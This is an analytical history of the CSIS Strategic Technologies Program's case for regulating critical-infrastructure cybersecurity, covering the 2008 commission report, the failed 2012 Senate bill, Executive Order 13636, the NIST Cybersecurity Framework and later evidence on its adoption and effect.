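# The CSIS Strategic Technologies Program on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and Critical Infrastructure Regulation

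## Why the 2008 CSIS commission called for cybersecurity regulation

The Strategic Technologies Program is a research program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Since 2008 its researchers have written about how the United States should protect the computer networks behind electric power, banking and communications. Private companies own most of those networks, so the policy question is whether the government should require the owners to secure them or publish advice and let the owners decide. The best-known product of the second approach is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes standards but does not regulate companies, first published it in 2014. James A. Lewis, who directed the CSIS program for many years,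 argued that voluntary action would not be enough, though the alternative he wanted was narrower than his more forceful statements suggest. The same dispute has since come up over AI companies' voluntary safety commitments.

CSIS, founded in 1962, is a bipartisan nonprofit that takes no policy positions of its own, so its scholars and commissions speak only for themselves. Lewis came to CSIS from government, where he had been a diplomat and, according to his CSIS profile, had worked on policy for encryption and high-tech exports to China. He is now a non-resident adviser at CSIS, and the Center for European Policy Analysis lists him as a distinguished fellow.

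In August 2007, after a wave of damaging attacks on US networks, CSIS set up a Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency, with Lewis as project director. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Jim Langevin and the Republican Michael McCaul, chaired it with Scott Charney and a retired general, Harry Raduege. The commission held more than 30 briefings with officials and industry experts. Its report, *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency*, came out in December 2008, a month before Barack Obama took office. It contains 25 recommendations, and its fourth chapter is titled "Regulate for Cybersecurity".

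Critical infrastructure usually means systems whose disruption would seriously damage national security, the economy or public safety. Washington tends to apply the term too broadly. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 18 critical sectors, and the CSIS commission suspected that officials were reluctant to tell any sector, or its supporters in Congress, that it was not critical. The commission wanted a stricter test that would count a system as critical only if losing it would immediately and seriously damage a key national function, much as an airliner depends on its engines but not its video screens. Four sectors met the test: energy, finance, information technology and communications (treated as one), and government services. Water did not, because an attack on one city's supply does not affect the next city's.

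### The policy under attack

The commission was arguing against *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, which the Bush administration released in February 2003. In *Statement on the National Strategy To Secure Cyberspace*, Bush (2003) acknowledged that private companies owned and ran most of the country's critical assets. The strategy left those companies largely responsible for securing them. The administration wrote, "Federal regulation will not become a primary means of securing cyberspace", and expected the market to supply "the major impetus".

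The Bush administration argued that a broad rule on how every corporation must configure its systems would pull them all toward a lowest common denominator, and that new technology would soon make the rule irrelevant. Companies might also end up with weaker and more uniform defences than before. But the administration was not quite as devoted to the market as its critics later implied. The executive summary of *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* accepted a government role where incentive problems lead to underinvestment in critical shared resources, provided that the benefits of intervening exceed the costs. To make the economic case for regulation, the commission therefore had only to show that this exception covered the power grid, the banks and the telephone network.

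### Public goods and opting out

In Chapter 4 of its report, the CSIS commission argued that a company has little reason to spend on national defence. The company has to keep its prices low enough to sell, please many kinds of customer and make a profit, and it would bear the whole cost of that spending but collect only part of the return. National defence is a public good, which benefits a whole society but gives no single person much reason to pay for it. The commission therefore concluded that "market forces alone will never provide" the security the nation needs.

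Suppose a power company can spend $10 million on protections that would spare it $6 million in expected losses. They would also spare everyone else who depends on the grid, such as hospitals, factories and households, another $30 million. The country as a whole would avoid $36 million in losses for $10 million, but the company would lose $4 million on the purchase, so even a careful, well-informed manager would turn it down.

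Lewis testified to a House subcommittee in *Examining the Cyber Threat to Critical Infrastructure and the American Economy* (2011) that companies' security spending buys assets that produce nothing. A research company still has a reason to spend, because thieves could take valuable designs, but a utility has fewer secrets to steal. Its main risk is an interruption of service, and until one happens, weak security may cost it almost nothing.

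The commission proposed that government and industry first work out how much security the market would supply on its own, and that regulation cover only the shortfall. In the invented example, the shortfall is the $10 million package. The commission did not estimate the actual shortfall for any sector.

The commissioners made a separate argument against "voluntary regulation", in which a standard already exists and companies have more or less agreed to follow it. They wrote that "companies can choose when to adhere", so some will do the minimum and others will comply in good times but drop out when business conditions make that attractive. The power company above might adopt the standard in a profitable year and shelve the work in a bad one, and no authority could object.

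The commission did not quantify this prediction, but Lewis later cited a case that came close to illustrating it. In August 2010, NIST published security standards for the "smart grid", the digitally controlled electricity network, after a consensus process with 475 private-sector participants. Lewis told the subcommittee that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had found in January 2011 that because the standards were voluntary, nobody could enforce them or even tell whether companies were following them. The government therefore would not have known if companies had opted out, though the finding does not prove that any did.

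In 2011 Lewis added an argument that has little to do with incentives. Hackers had broken into Google even though it had ample skill and money. "Pros always beat amateurs", he said, and the professionals in this case were foreign intelligence services. This is a good argument against relying on companies alone, but a weaker one for regulation, because a legal duty would not have given Google the capabilities of an intelligence service. Lewis therefore asked for regulation as one part of a defence that also used the military, diplomacy and the police.

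### Who would write the rules

The commissioners disliked conventional regulation almost as much as voluntary regulation, because detailed rules change slowly and people who must follow a set practice stop looking for a better one. They proposed that companies in each sector draw up best practices suited to their field. The agency that already regulated the sector would turn those practices into binding rules and check that companies met them. A new National Office for Cyberspace in the White House would set the benchmarks, review each agency's rules and remove conflicts between them.

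The CSIS commission considered giving regulatory power to DHS or to the new White House office, but rejected both options. The commissioners preferred to build on the industry knowledge of existing regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The White House office could not order an independent agency to change a rule, but it could tell the president if it found one inadequate. By March 2011, Lewis had changed his position somewhat. He told the House subcommittee that DHS was best placed to develop standards, together with the Defense Department and NIST, and to work with the sector regulators on compliance.

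One of the two working models the commission had in mind was the electric grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) proposes the grid's reliability standards, which by law cover cybersecurity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a proposed standard if it serves the public interest, or sends it back for the process to start again. FERC can also direct NERC to address a particular matter. Once a standard takes effect, NERC monitors the companies and can penalise violators, who may appeal to FERC.

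The commissioners conceded that this model was "not perfect" and that FERC needed stronger powers. They did not mention that the model had barely taken effect and that nobody had yet seen its results. The standards then in force had a three-year phase-in, and certain companies did not have to be ready for an audit on specific requirements until 2009 or 2010.

The other model was the response to Y2K, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The government educated companies and worked with them on fixes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required publicly traded companies to report what they had done to protect their networks and operations from disruption. The commission judged that this requirement did as much as anything else to get safeguards in place. The SEC rule required only disclosure, so a company could comply without meeting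 any technical standard. Y2K was also an easier problem than cybersecurity, because everyone knew the defect and the date, and no adversary was looking for a way around the repairs.

Other proposals in Chapter 4 include regulating the industrial control systems that run physical equipment and using federal purchasing to push software makers toward safer default settings. But only the sector rules would have given the owners of private infrastructure a general duty to secure their networks.

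### Innovation and paperwork

Opponents replied that regulation would stifle innovation. Lewis answered them in *Innovation and Cybersecurity Regulation*, a 2009 essay for the website CircleID that called the previous decade's policy "faith-based cybersecurity". He granted that a rule can block experimentation when it dictates a technology, such as a particular encryption standard, but argued that rules can also create a market for safety. After a series of boiler explosions, the first federal safety regulations led steamboat makers to build safer engines. Aircraft continued to improve under safety requirements. Car makers resisted seat belts and safety glass but later found that safety helped sell cars. He added that years without regulation had not produced the promised security innovations.

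The commission's follow-up report, CSIS's *Cybersecurity Two Years Later* (2011), used the same history to show how long such rules take. Steamboats exploded for 40 years before Congress acted. Air safety rules came 23 years after the first fatal crash, and car safety rules took more than half a century.

These examples refute the claim that regulation and innovation cannot go together, but they are weaker evidence that regulation would work for cybersecurity. Lewis picked three successes, and in all three the hazard was mostly physics or human error. Attackers, unlike these hazards, can study the rules and exploit the gaps. Michael Hammer, a reader who replied under Lewis's essay, made the related point that where roads are hostile, car buyers get armour plating and bullet-resistant glass from specialist firms, although no regulation requires it.

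Hammer also asked why anyone should expect the government to do better with private networks than it had with its own. Congress had passed the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) in 2002 to make agencies secure their systems, and he listed four breaches at the State Department since then. The CSIS commission had already conceded much of this. The commissioners wrote that bad regulation can make matters worse by "creating a false sense of security", and they gave FISMA as their example because it rewarded agencies for reviewing documents and not for making networks safer.

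The commission proposed that the government tell companies what outcomes to achieve and let them choose the means. This approach is attractive, but it needs an outcome measure, such as a count of successful break-ins, that a regulator can check and a company cannot easily game. Chapter 4 does not provide one. By 2011, Lewis could at least point to practices that had a visible effect at an agency that had suffered heavy losses to hackers. It had adopted the Consensus Audit Guidelines, a short list of technical controls, and its deputy chief information officer told him that the first four stopped most attacks. This is one official's account, and it concerns only that agency's government systems.

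### The challenge to the market-failure premise

Writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, Eli Dourado (2012) criticized the commission's economic reasoning in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* He quoted its line about market forces and argued that it rested on a common mistake. Analysts, he complained, tend to declare a market failure when they see an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on a bystander. A market failure exists only when a trade that would leave someone better off and nobody worse off does not happen.

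If the protections in the invented example spared the power company $12 million of its own losses instead of $6 million, the company would buy them for its own sake. Hospitals and households would still receive the other $30 million in benefits without paying, but a regulator would have nothing to correct. Economists call such an externality inframarginal because the outside benefit comes from spending the firm would do anyway. The case for regulation depends on how much the *next* precaution, which the firm is not taking, would benefit others. Dourado thought that benefit might be small, since a serious disruption would cost the owners enormous sums.

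His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cited surveys in which executives ranked security highly, and one in which 63 percent of financial firms had raised their security budgets. This shows that firms spend money on security, but he admitted that nobody can tell from observation whether a given amount is right. He also cited an estimate that firms spend too much on security, but it dates from 2000.

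Dourado's best point was that the case for regulation gave few specific examples of precautions a regulator would require that firms were not already taking. He supposed that self-interest already led firms to take commonsense measures. But in CSIS's 2011 follow-up, the commissioners reported survey data in which about half of companies still relied on easily cracked passwords for sensitive functions, including control systems. Two years after his first paper, Dourado himself cited an estimate, in *Why the Cybersecurity Framework Will Make Us Less Secure* (Dourado and Castillo 2014), that basic routine practices could have prevented 89 percent of the previous year's data breaches. Firms may neglect such practices out of ignorance, as Dourado suspected, rather than for lack of incentive, but a rule against weak passwords would help in either case.

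Dourado's argument covers only unregulated firms. He allowed that a utility may well underinvest in security where the state fixes its rate of return, though he would call that a government failure and so would have looked for ways to bring in competition. That label does not make the grid, the commission's leading example, any safer. Dourado and Castillo came closer to the commission's position than their paper's title suggests. They wanted insurers to price cyber risk and so push clients to improve their security, but they conceded that some brokers had not sold a single policy in about a decade. To get the market going, they suggested that federal agencies buy coverage first and that governments then require chartered utilities to do the same, which is also a mandate.

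The commission's premise gives a sound reason to expect some underinvestment, most plausibly where an outage spreads far beyond the company's own customers, but it does not establish how large the shortfall is. Seventeen years after the commission's report, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) found in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* that the literature still consisted mostly of anecdotes and examples. They favour new rules for some sectors, such as water, but suspect that regulation may have gone too far in others.

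A market failure also does not by itself show that regulation is the right remedy. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Assessing Cybersecurity Activities at NIST and DHS* accepted that insecure technology harms third parties but still preferred to let courts assign liability. The commission itself allowed that economic incentives might "supplant" regulation in some areas.

In his 2009 essay, Lewis rightly argued that regulation should be judged by whether industries were safer than they would have been without it. He was replying to critics who had pointed out that regulated industries suffered breaches too. He believed that banks were safer because of regulation and that their losses would otherwise have been far worse, but he offered no comparison. There was little to compare, since a 2008 GAO study had found essentially no cyber regulation outside the financial sector.

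In its 2011 follow-up, the commission reported that Obama administration officials had opposed regulating the private sector, partly out of concern for innovation. The commission set a standard for the year ahead: "No regulations mean inadequate progress."

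## The failed 2012 bill, Executive Order 13636 and the NIST Framework

The *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* would have written much of the commission's proposal into law, though it put DHS in charge where the commission had preferred the sector regulators. Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate on 14 February 2012 with two Democrats, Jay Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein. The bill failed that November. Three months later President Obama told NIST to write a voluntary framework instead.

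### What the bill would have let DHS require

The law firm WilmerHale described the bill's procedure in *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing*. DHS would have had 90 days to rank sectors by risk. It would then have designated particular systems as "covered critical infrastructure" and, within a year, issued performance requirements for each sector. As the commission had proposed, the requirements would have set results and left the means to the owners. Owners would have had to prepare response plans, report incidents, and either certify their compliance every year or hire an outside assessor. Those who complied would not have owed punitive damages if an attack succeeded.

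DHS could have designated a system only if damage to it could reasonably lead to a mass casualty event with "an extraordinary number of fatalities", mass evacuations with prolonged absence, catastrophic economic damage, or a severe loss of national security capability. An owner could still have gained an exemption by showing that its security was already good enough, and DHS could have exempted a sector if its existing rules were strict enough. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, also says that companies could propose the requirements themselves.

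### Lewis's two objections

In *Securing America's Future*, his testimony of 16 February 2012, Lewis told the committee that continuing with a voluntary, market-driven approach was "irresponsible and guarantees a successful attack against our nation". He thought the attack was unlikely to cause mass casualties and compared its probable damage to that of the 2003 Northeast blackout, the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and Stuxnet, the malicious code that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear facility. He said none of these had caused casualties.

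He therefore thought the bill's damage threshold was far too high. He argued that if the law covered only systems whose failure would cause mass casualties or evacuations, Congress would be "writing target lists for our attackers", who would go after whatever it left out. The blackout supports his argument, since a repeat lasting weeks might kill few people and still do great harm. The flash crash is a weaker example, because the bill also covered systems whose loss could substantially disrupt a US financial market.

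Paul Rosenzweig of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied in *Senate Cybersecurity Bill* (2012) that any list of protected systems implies a list of unprotected ones, and that nobody can protect everything all the time. He is right, and his argument applies equally to the narrow mandate that Lewis favoured, but it does not settle which systems should be protected.

Lewis also criticized Section 104, which exempted commercial information technology. He accepted the clause that stopped DHS from telling companies how to write code or design chips, but objected that the section also barred agencies from regulating installation, maintenance and repair, which attackers often exploit. He proposed calling this the "Huawei exemption", after the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment.

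His example was the smart electricity meter, which encrypts the data it sends about a household's power use. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders cannot predict, but a good random number generator is hard to build and can be expensive. In 2010 researchers found that some meters instead picked numbers at random from a fixed list. If the list held 10,000 numbers, a thief with a copy would need at most 10,000 guesses, which a laptop can make in moments. Lewis said clever teenagers could defeat this kind of scheme in the 1990s, yet under Section 104 no federal agency could ask for a fix.

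That was probably too strong. Rosenzweig reported that the bill's supporters said the government would set the required result and let the market find a way to achieve it. On this reading, DHS could have required a utility to keep its customers' data secret, and the utility could have demanded better meters from its supplier. But DHS could not have ordered the utility to stop using the faulty meter model, because the requirements could not dictate whether a company used any commercial product, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2012). Rosenzweig shared some of Lewis's unease, noting that much malicious activity exploits gaps in the underlying code and that the exemption seemed to put the whole burden on utilities and banks rather than on the companies that sold them the software.

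Lewis still wanted the bill to pass, with changes. He praised the minimalist approach of Section 105, which set out the owners' duties and avoided prescriptive rules. He also asked Congress to look for ways to let companies recover their costs, which follows from his view that they were paying for a public good.

### The opponents and the vote

Rosenzweig wanted Congress to pass the parts of the bill that made it easier for companies to share threat information, and to consider regulation later if sharing proved insufficient. He called the performance requirements "merely an agreement to agree". Nobody could estimate their cost, because nobody had written them. They might be cheap if owners only had to disconnect some critical systems from the internet, or very expensive if owners had to install elaborate detection software. He also cited testimony by Stewart Baker, a former DHS official,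 that a company using all its rights under the bill could delay any security measures for eight to ten years. Rosenzweig acknowledged that Baker's estimate could equally support a faster and tougher law.

Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, feared that the requirements would grow. He warned at the February hearing that a light touch "can turn into a stranglehold", according to ZwillGen's *Dire Warnings and a Few Fireworks at Committee Hearing*. On 1 March John McCain and seven other Republican senators introduced a rival bill that focused on information sharing.

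The most ambitious argument against regulation was that it could never keep up with technology. In *A Congressional Guide* (2013), Rosenzweig, Bucci and Inserra of the Heritage Foundation pointed out that a major rule takes at least 24 to 36 months to write and implement, while computers' processing power had historically doubled every 18 to 24 months. They concluded that any cybersecurity rule would be out of date when it appeared, and that attackers would go around it as the Germans went around the Maginot Line. But faster processors do not by themselves make a defence obsolete. A rule requiring prompt security updates would stay useful long after one naming a particular antivirus product was out of date. The Heritage writers did not think the market was working, either. They conceded that a company's poor security harms others, and wanted Congress to make firms liable for losses caused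 by their negligence.

The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, preferred incentives such as lighter audits and protection from lawsuits. It set out its case a few years after the bill's defeat, in *Input to the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity*. The group noted that health care had long been subject to cybersecurity regulation and had one of the worst records of any sector. This is a fair warning, but the group also observed that stolen patient records sell for about ten times as much as stolen credit card data, so hospitals might have done badly under any rules. The group allowed that regulation can work where it is already part of an industry's economics, as with municipal water utilities, a category that includes some of the companies Lewis worried about most.

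The sponsors tried to win over opponents with a revised bill, introduced on 19 July, that replaced the DHS requirements with voluntary practices proposed by industry and adopted by a DHS-chaired council of federal agencies. An owner who joined the program would choose its own measures and either certify under penalty of perjury that they worked or submit an outside assessment. In return, it would get protection from punitive damages, faster security clearances for its staff and priority for technical help. The revision also lowered the threshold slightly by dropping the phrase about an extraordinary number of fatalities. The only firm requirement left was that owners of the most critical systems report significant incidents.

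But Section 103(g) would have let any agency that already regulated an industry's security make the voluntary practices mandatory for that industry. An agency that had not done so within a year would have had to explain why to Congress. The clause created no new powers, but it put pressure on regulators to use the ones they had. Rosenzweig and colleagues cited it as one reason the revision did not satisfy opponents.

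In August a Senate vote on cloture, the motion to end debate, fell short of the 60 votes it needed. Majority Leader Harry Reid brought the bill back on 14 November, and cloture failed again, with 51 votes in favor and 47 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB2105* (2012). A majority of the Senate was thus willing to move ahead with a bill that most companies could have ignored, apart from the incident reports.

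### Executive Order 13636

Obama signed his order on 12 February 2013. *Executive Order 13636* (2013) kept some of the revised bill's design but had to work without Congress. Under Section 12, the order gives agencies no regulatory authority they did not already have.

Section 7 required NIST to publish a preliminary framework within 240 days and a final one within a year. The Framework had to be flexible and technology-neutral, and "to the fullest extent possible" NIST was to use voluntary consensus standards, which industry groups agree on among themselves. None of the major bills of the previous four years had proposed giving NIST this job, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014).

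Section 8 set up a voluntary program to encourage companies to use the Framework and directed three departments to recommend incentives. The order did not limit companies' liability, which was the most valuable incentive in the 2012 bill. The Congressional Research Service explained that a president would struggle to do so without Congress.

Section 9 gave DHS 150 days to list the infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. DHS could not list "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". This kept part of the exemption that Lewis had attacked, although the order did not repeat the ban on regulating installation and maintenance. DHS would notify the owners confidentially, which partly addressed the worry that the list would show attackers what to target. Listed owners had no new duties, and the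 main effect of listing was that agencies would report to the president on whether these owners were taking part in the voluntary program.

Section 10 of the executive order created a way for the voluntary Framework to lead to mandatory requirements. Agencies that regulated infrastructure security had to compare their existing rules with the preliminary Framework and report whether those rules were sufficient and whether they had clear authority to require more. If the rules fell short, the agencies had to propose a remedy within 90 days of the final Framework's publication.

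Congress had already authorised DHS to set security standards for chemical facilities, and those standards covered cyberthreats. If DHS had found them weaker than the Framework, it could have proposed a rule requiring plants to adopt the missing parts. Plants would have been legally required to comply once the rule was final. The Coast Guard had similar power over ports and ships. No agency had comparable power over companies that sold ordinary commercial software, so the Framework would remain voluntary for them.

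The order also had little authority over independent regulators such as FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agencies the 2008 commission had wanted to build on. Section 10 only "encouraged" them to consider taking action. They kept their existing powers and could use the Framework if they chose to.

Rosenzweig and colleagues took the order as a sign that Obama favoured regulation. The text gave some support to that reading, but little new regulation followed. The reviews focused on DHS, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration concluded that existing rules, together with "strong voluntary partnerships", could deal with the risks. The Framework might still carry some legal weight in court, because someone suing a company after a breach could cite it as evidence of what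 reasonable care requires.

### The framework Lewis wanted

Lewis welcomed the order as "a major development", provided the government carried it out correctly. In March 2013 he sent NIST a two-page submission, *Some Suggestions for a Cybersecurity Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. He wanted a document of under ten pages, written for senior executives rather than engineers. He said NIST should begin with its own view of what was necessary and then adjust it in response to comments, because a framework "is not a survey or an election".

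A year after calling the voluntary approach irresponsible, Lewis advised NIST to write its measures as voluntary ones. He said any mandatory use should be limited to a small number of facilities, for example by confining it to four or five sectors: electric power, telecommunications, finance, government services and perhaps some transport networks. The government could narrow it further to the areas that mattered most for national defence. Lewis had also wanted minimal regulation in 2012, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. But his advice would leave much infrastructure under no legal duty, which was his complaint about the bill's threshold. The two positions are consistent only if most other companies would take the basic precautions voluntarily.

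Lewis proposed ten of them:

1. Allow only approved applications to run on company networks ("whitelisting").
2. Automate and track the updating of operating systems and applications.
3. Restrict administrator privileges, including remote access.
4. Keep an inventory of every device on the network.
5. Stop relying on passwords alone to verify users.
6. Monitor the network's activity and security continuously.
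7. Arrange for internet providers to screen incoming traffic.
8. Create ways to obtain information about potential attacks.
9. Plan for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic.
10. Keep backups of valuable data off the network.

He asked NIST to include only measures that data showed would reduce break-ins, disruption or the theft of information. The 2008 report had lacked this kind of outcome measure.

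Lewis presented most of his evidence in *Raising the Bar for Cybersecurity*, a CSIS paper published on the day Obama signed the order. Its main source was Australia's Defence Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that had studied a year of incidents across the Australian government. The agency found that four steps could prevent more than 85 percent of intrusions: whitelisting, updating applications, updating operating systems and limiting administrator privileges. These correspond to the first three items on Lewis's list. At one Australian department, the four steps stopped all 327 intrusion attempts made in 2011, while traditional security measures missed 287 of them.

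These numbers are impressive, but they come from government networks and cannot include undetected intrusions. Lewis's summary also overstates the 85 percent figure. It presents the figure as the fall in risk that agencies and companies saw after adopting the steps, but the body of the paper describes it as the share of intrusions that the steps can prevent. Still, the Australian agency found the steps more effective in 2011 than in 2010, which is direct evidence against the claim that any fixed standard quickly becomes useless.

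The paper gives less support for the other measures. When NASA began monitoring its networks continuously, it found dozens of vulnerable devices that its administrators had not known about, which is a good reason to keep an inventory. The paper gives no comparable figures for the backups or the denial-of-service plans. The eighth measure is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that sharing information about attacks is "passive and reactive" and will always miss many of them. By the test Lewis set for NIST, his list should probably have been shorter, and in the same submission he recommended concentrating on five or six strategies.

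The Australian data also complicate Lewis's case for regulation. Rough estimates suggested that the four steps saved more in repairs and incident response than they cost. If so, a company that neglected them was losing money, and a short, clear guide for executives might be enough to persuade it to adopt them. The public-good argument applies to precautions that cost a company more than they save it, and Lewis had much less data on those.

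### What NIST published

NIST released *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* on 12 February 2014, after consulting hundreds of organisations. It is about 40 pages long and has three parts. The core sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and divides these into 98 desired outcomes, such as having an inventory of devices. The implementation tiers describe how thoroughly a company manages cyber risk, from "partial" (the lowest) to "adaptive" (the highest). A profile is a company's selection of outcomes from the core. The company draws up one profile of its present state and another of the state it wants to reach, then plans work to close the gap between them.

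The Framework is voluntary and has no short list of things to do first. Lewis reported in *Raising the Bar* that the Australian agency considered whitelisting the most important step a company could take, and in his submission he put it first among the steps companies "must take". The 2014 Framework does not name it among the 98 outcomes. Under the closest outcome, a company controls access to its systems according to the principle of "least functionality", meaning a computer should be able to do only what its job requires. NIST listed references to other standards beside each outcome, and a reader who followed one of these to NIST's much longer catalogue of security controls would find whitelisting there as one option. The executives Lewis wanted to reach probably would not look that far, though an engineer might.

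NIST took this approach partly because the same security measure doesn't suit every system. A control computer in a power station runs the same few programs for years and is easy to whitelist, while a software developer's laptop may need new programs every day. The order had also directed NIST to be flexible and to draw on what industry had already agreed, so a list of ten federal mandates would have been hard to reconcile with its instructions.

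The order gave NIST less reason to leave out results. Section 7 called for a "performance-based" approach, but the measurement guidance it required was about how well a company was implementing the Framework. In line with this, a company assesses its own tier by how it manages risk, regardless of whether its break-ins have fallen.

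## Whether the voluntary Framework worked

Lewis (2015), in *Building a More Secure Cyber Future*, told the Senate Commerce Committee that there was too little data to say whether the Framework was working. He testified on 4 February, when the Framework was just under a year old.

Lewis rejected the number of companies that had adopted the Framework as a measure of its success, because a company might carry out the recommendations badly, or carry them out well and still be breached by a capable attacker. His example was Sony, which North Korean hackers had attacked a few months earlier. Sony did not appear to have followed most of the Framework's recommendations, but he thought it unclear whether following them would have kept the hackers out.

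Nobody had a reliable count of the companies using the Framework. NIST had asked companies about their experience and by October 2014 had received just over 50 replies, most of them supportive. Lewis pointed out that companies with good stories to tell were the most likely to reply. They also had a motive to praise the Framework, since its success would weaken the case for stronger measures.

Lewis suggested a compulsory survey instead. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, can make companies answer questions under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on mobilising industry for national defence. It could choose a proper sample and estimate adoption by sector and company size. Lewis added that any resistance to the survey would be "a good indication of intent". That seems unfair, because a company might reasonably worry that hackers would learn from leaked answers where its defences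 were weak.

### The FBI test

Lewis wanted to know whether hackers were breaking in less often and stealing less data. According to press reports, the FBI told 3,000 companies in 2013 that they had been hacked. Lewis said a lower number in 2015 would indicate that the Framework was successful.

But the number of notices depends on how many break-ins the FBI discovers as well as how many occur. Suppose hackers broke into 10,000 companies in 2013 and the FBI discovered 30 percent of the break-ins, which would account for the 3,000 notices. If hackers broke into 7,000 companies in 2015 and the FBI discovered 60 percent, it would send 4,200 notices. Lewis's measure would then suggest that security had worsened, even though hackers had broken into fewer companies.

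The count could also fall for reasons unrelated to the Framework. The FBI might move agents to other work, or hackers might switch to ransomware, whose victims don't need the FBI to tell them they were hacked because they find their files locked and receive a demand for payment. The count also includes both companies that used the Framework and companies that didn't. Lewis discussed the Framework again in 2021 and 2022 but didn't give a later figure.

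The compulsory survey could have provided a better test if it had also covered break-ins. Researchers could then have compared companies that adopted the Framework with similar ones that did not, ideally over several years, since the adopters might have been more careful to begin with.

### What GAO found

The agencies responsible for the 16 critical sectors relied on voluntary answers to their questions, and GAO repeatedly found that they had learned little about the Framework's use. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (February 2018) recommended that all nine agencies develop ways to find out who had adopted it. Two years later only two had done so, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). The auditors also interviewed 12 organisations, all of which used the Framework at least in part, but GAO had chosen them from lists of known users.

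GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reported that by November 2021 the agencies had determined the extent of adoption, at least among certain organisations, in three of the 16 sectors. They had taken first steps towards doing so in four sectors and no steps in the other nine. Two of the first three sectors provide little evidence of voluntary adoption. In the defence industry, the Pentagon found that about 95 percent of the relevant contracts contained a clause requiring NIST security measures. In the government sector, federal agencies had been required to use the Framework since May 2017, and a year later reviewers rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk.

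The remaining sector is water, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered free security assessments and 146 of the 264 eligible utilities had adopted the Framework. They reported carrying out 38 percent of the activities that EPA had drawn from it at their first assessment, and 50 percent after two follow-ups. This is progress, but the utilities had asked for help and EPA gave them action plans, so the help may have contributed as much as the Framework. EPA was also counting precautions, the kind of measure Lewis had warned about in 2015.

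In other sectors, the agencies ran into the problem Lewis had predicted. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food sector and got too few answers to use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within DHS in 2018, heard from 100 small and medium-sized businesses, 63 of which used the Framework. But CISA was responsible for eight sectors, each with thousands of businesses. The Treasury told GAO that it could not compel financial firms to answer. Its officials also thought the firms were unlikely to implement the Framework unless their regulators required it.

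People had downloaded the Framework more than 1.7 million times by June 2022, according to NIST's *Initial Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information (RFI)* (2022). Most of the roughly 130 respondents found it useful, many because it was flexible and voluntary, and numerous respondents also asked for better ways to measure results. The government therefore had good reason to think that the Framework was popular eight years after its release, but it had almost no idea how many break-ins the Framework had prevented.

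### Pipelines before and after Colonial

Pipelines are the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Until 2021, pipeline companies had voluntary guidelines, and nobody monitored whether they followed them. On 7 May 2021, criminals used ransomware to attack Colonial Pipeline, which carries gasoline and jet fuel from Houston to the Southeast. The attack led to regional fuel shortages.

Colonial's chief executive later told Congress that the hackers had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. In his 2013 list, Lewis had told companies to stop relying on passwords alone. A binding rule requiring this would have closed the route if Colonial had applied it to the old account, which it thought nobody was using.

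The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Later in May it ordered operators of critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and check their practices against the guidelines. In July it ordered them to adopt specific protections against ransomware, write a recovery plan and review the design of their networks. Operators complained that the July directive was too prescriptive. A year later TSA rewrote it to specify results and let each company propose its own methods, much as the 2008 commission had recommended.

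TSA did not need a new law for any of this. It had been able to issue binding directives for years but had chosen to rely on guidelines. The pipeline case is therefore evidence against leaving security to the companies, but it does not show that the failure of the 2012 bill was to blame.

There is little public evidence on whether the directives have reduced break-ins. TSA can now check whether companies have recovery plans and penalise those that do not, which is an improvement on guidelines that nobody monitored. But several years without another shutdown would prove little, because shutdowns on Colonial's scale were rare before the directives too.

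### A correlation and a trillion dollars

Later in July 2021, Lewis published a CSIS commentary, *Improving Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Control Systems Is Only a First Step*. President Biden had just signed a memorandum that set voluntary security goals for infrastructure companies. Lewis wrote that the country had been setting goals and offering guidance since 2012 and that "It's not enough." He wanted Congress first to require companies to report major incidents and then to draft mandatory standards.

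He wrote that "there is a correlation between greater regulatory authority and better cybersecurity" across sectors. He named pipelines as a sector with weak oversight but gave no data and did not say how he measured security. The claim is plausible, since a company that expects an inspection has an extra reason to fix its defences, but sectors also differ in other ways. Large banks have strict regulators and a lot of money to spend on security, so their defences might be better than a small utility's under any rules. The federal agencies that did poorly in 2018 had been legally required to secure their systems since 2002.

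Lewis also blamed the bill's failure for "more than a decade" of economic loss, "probably more than $1 trillion in aggregate". The bill had failed less than nine years earlier, and he did not explain where the figure came from. To support it, he would have needed estimates of total losses from hacking and of the share that the bill would have prevented. If that share were a quarter, total losses would have had to exceed $4 trillion for his figure to be right. A quarter seems high, given the bill's narrow coverage, which Lewis had criticised in 2012.

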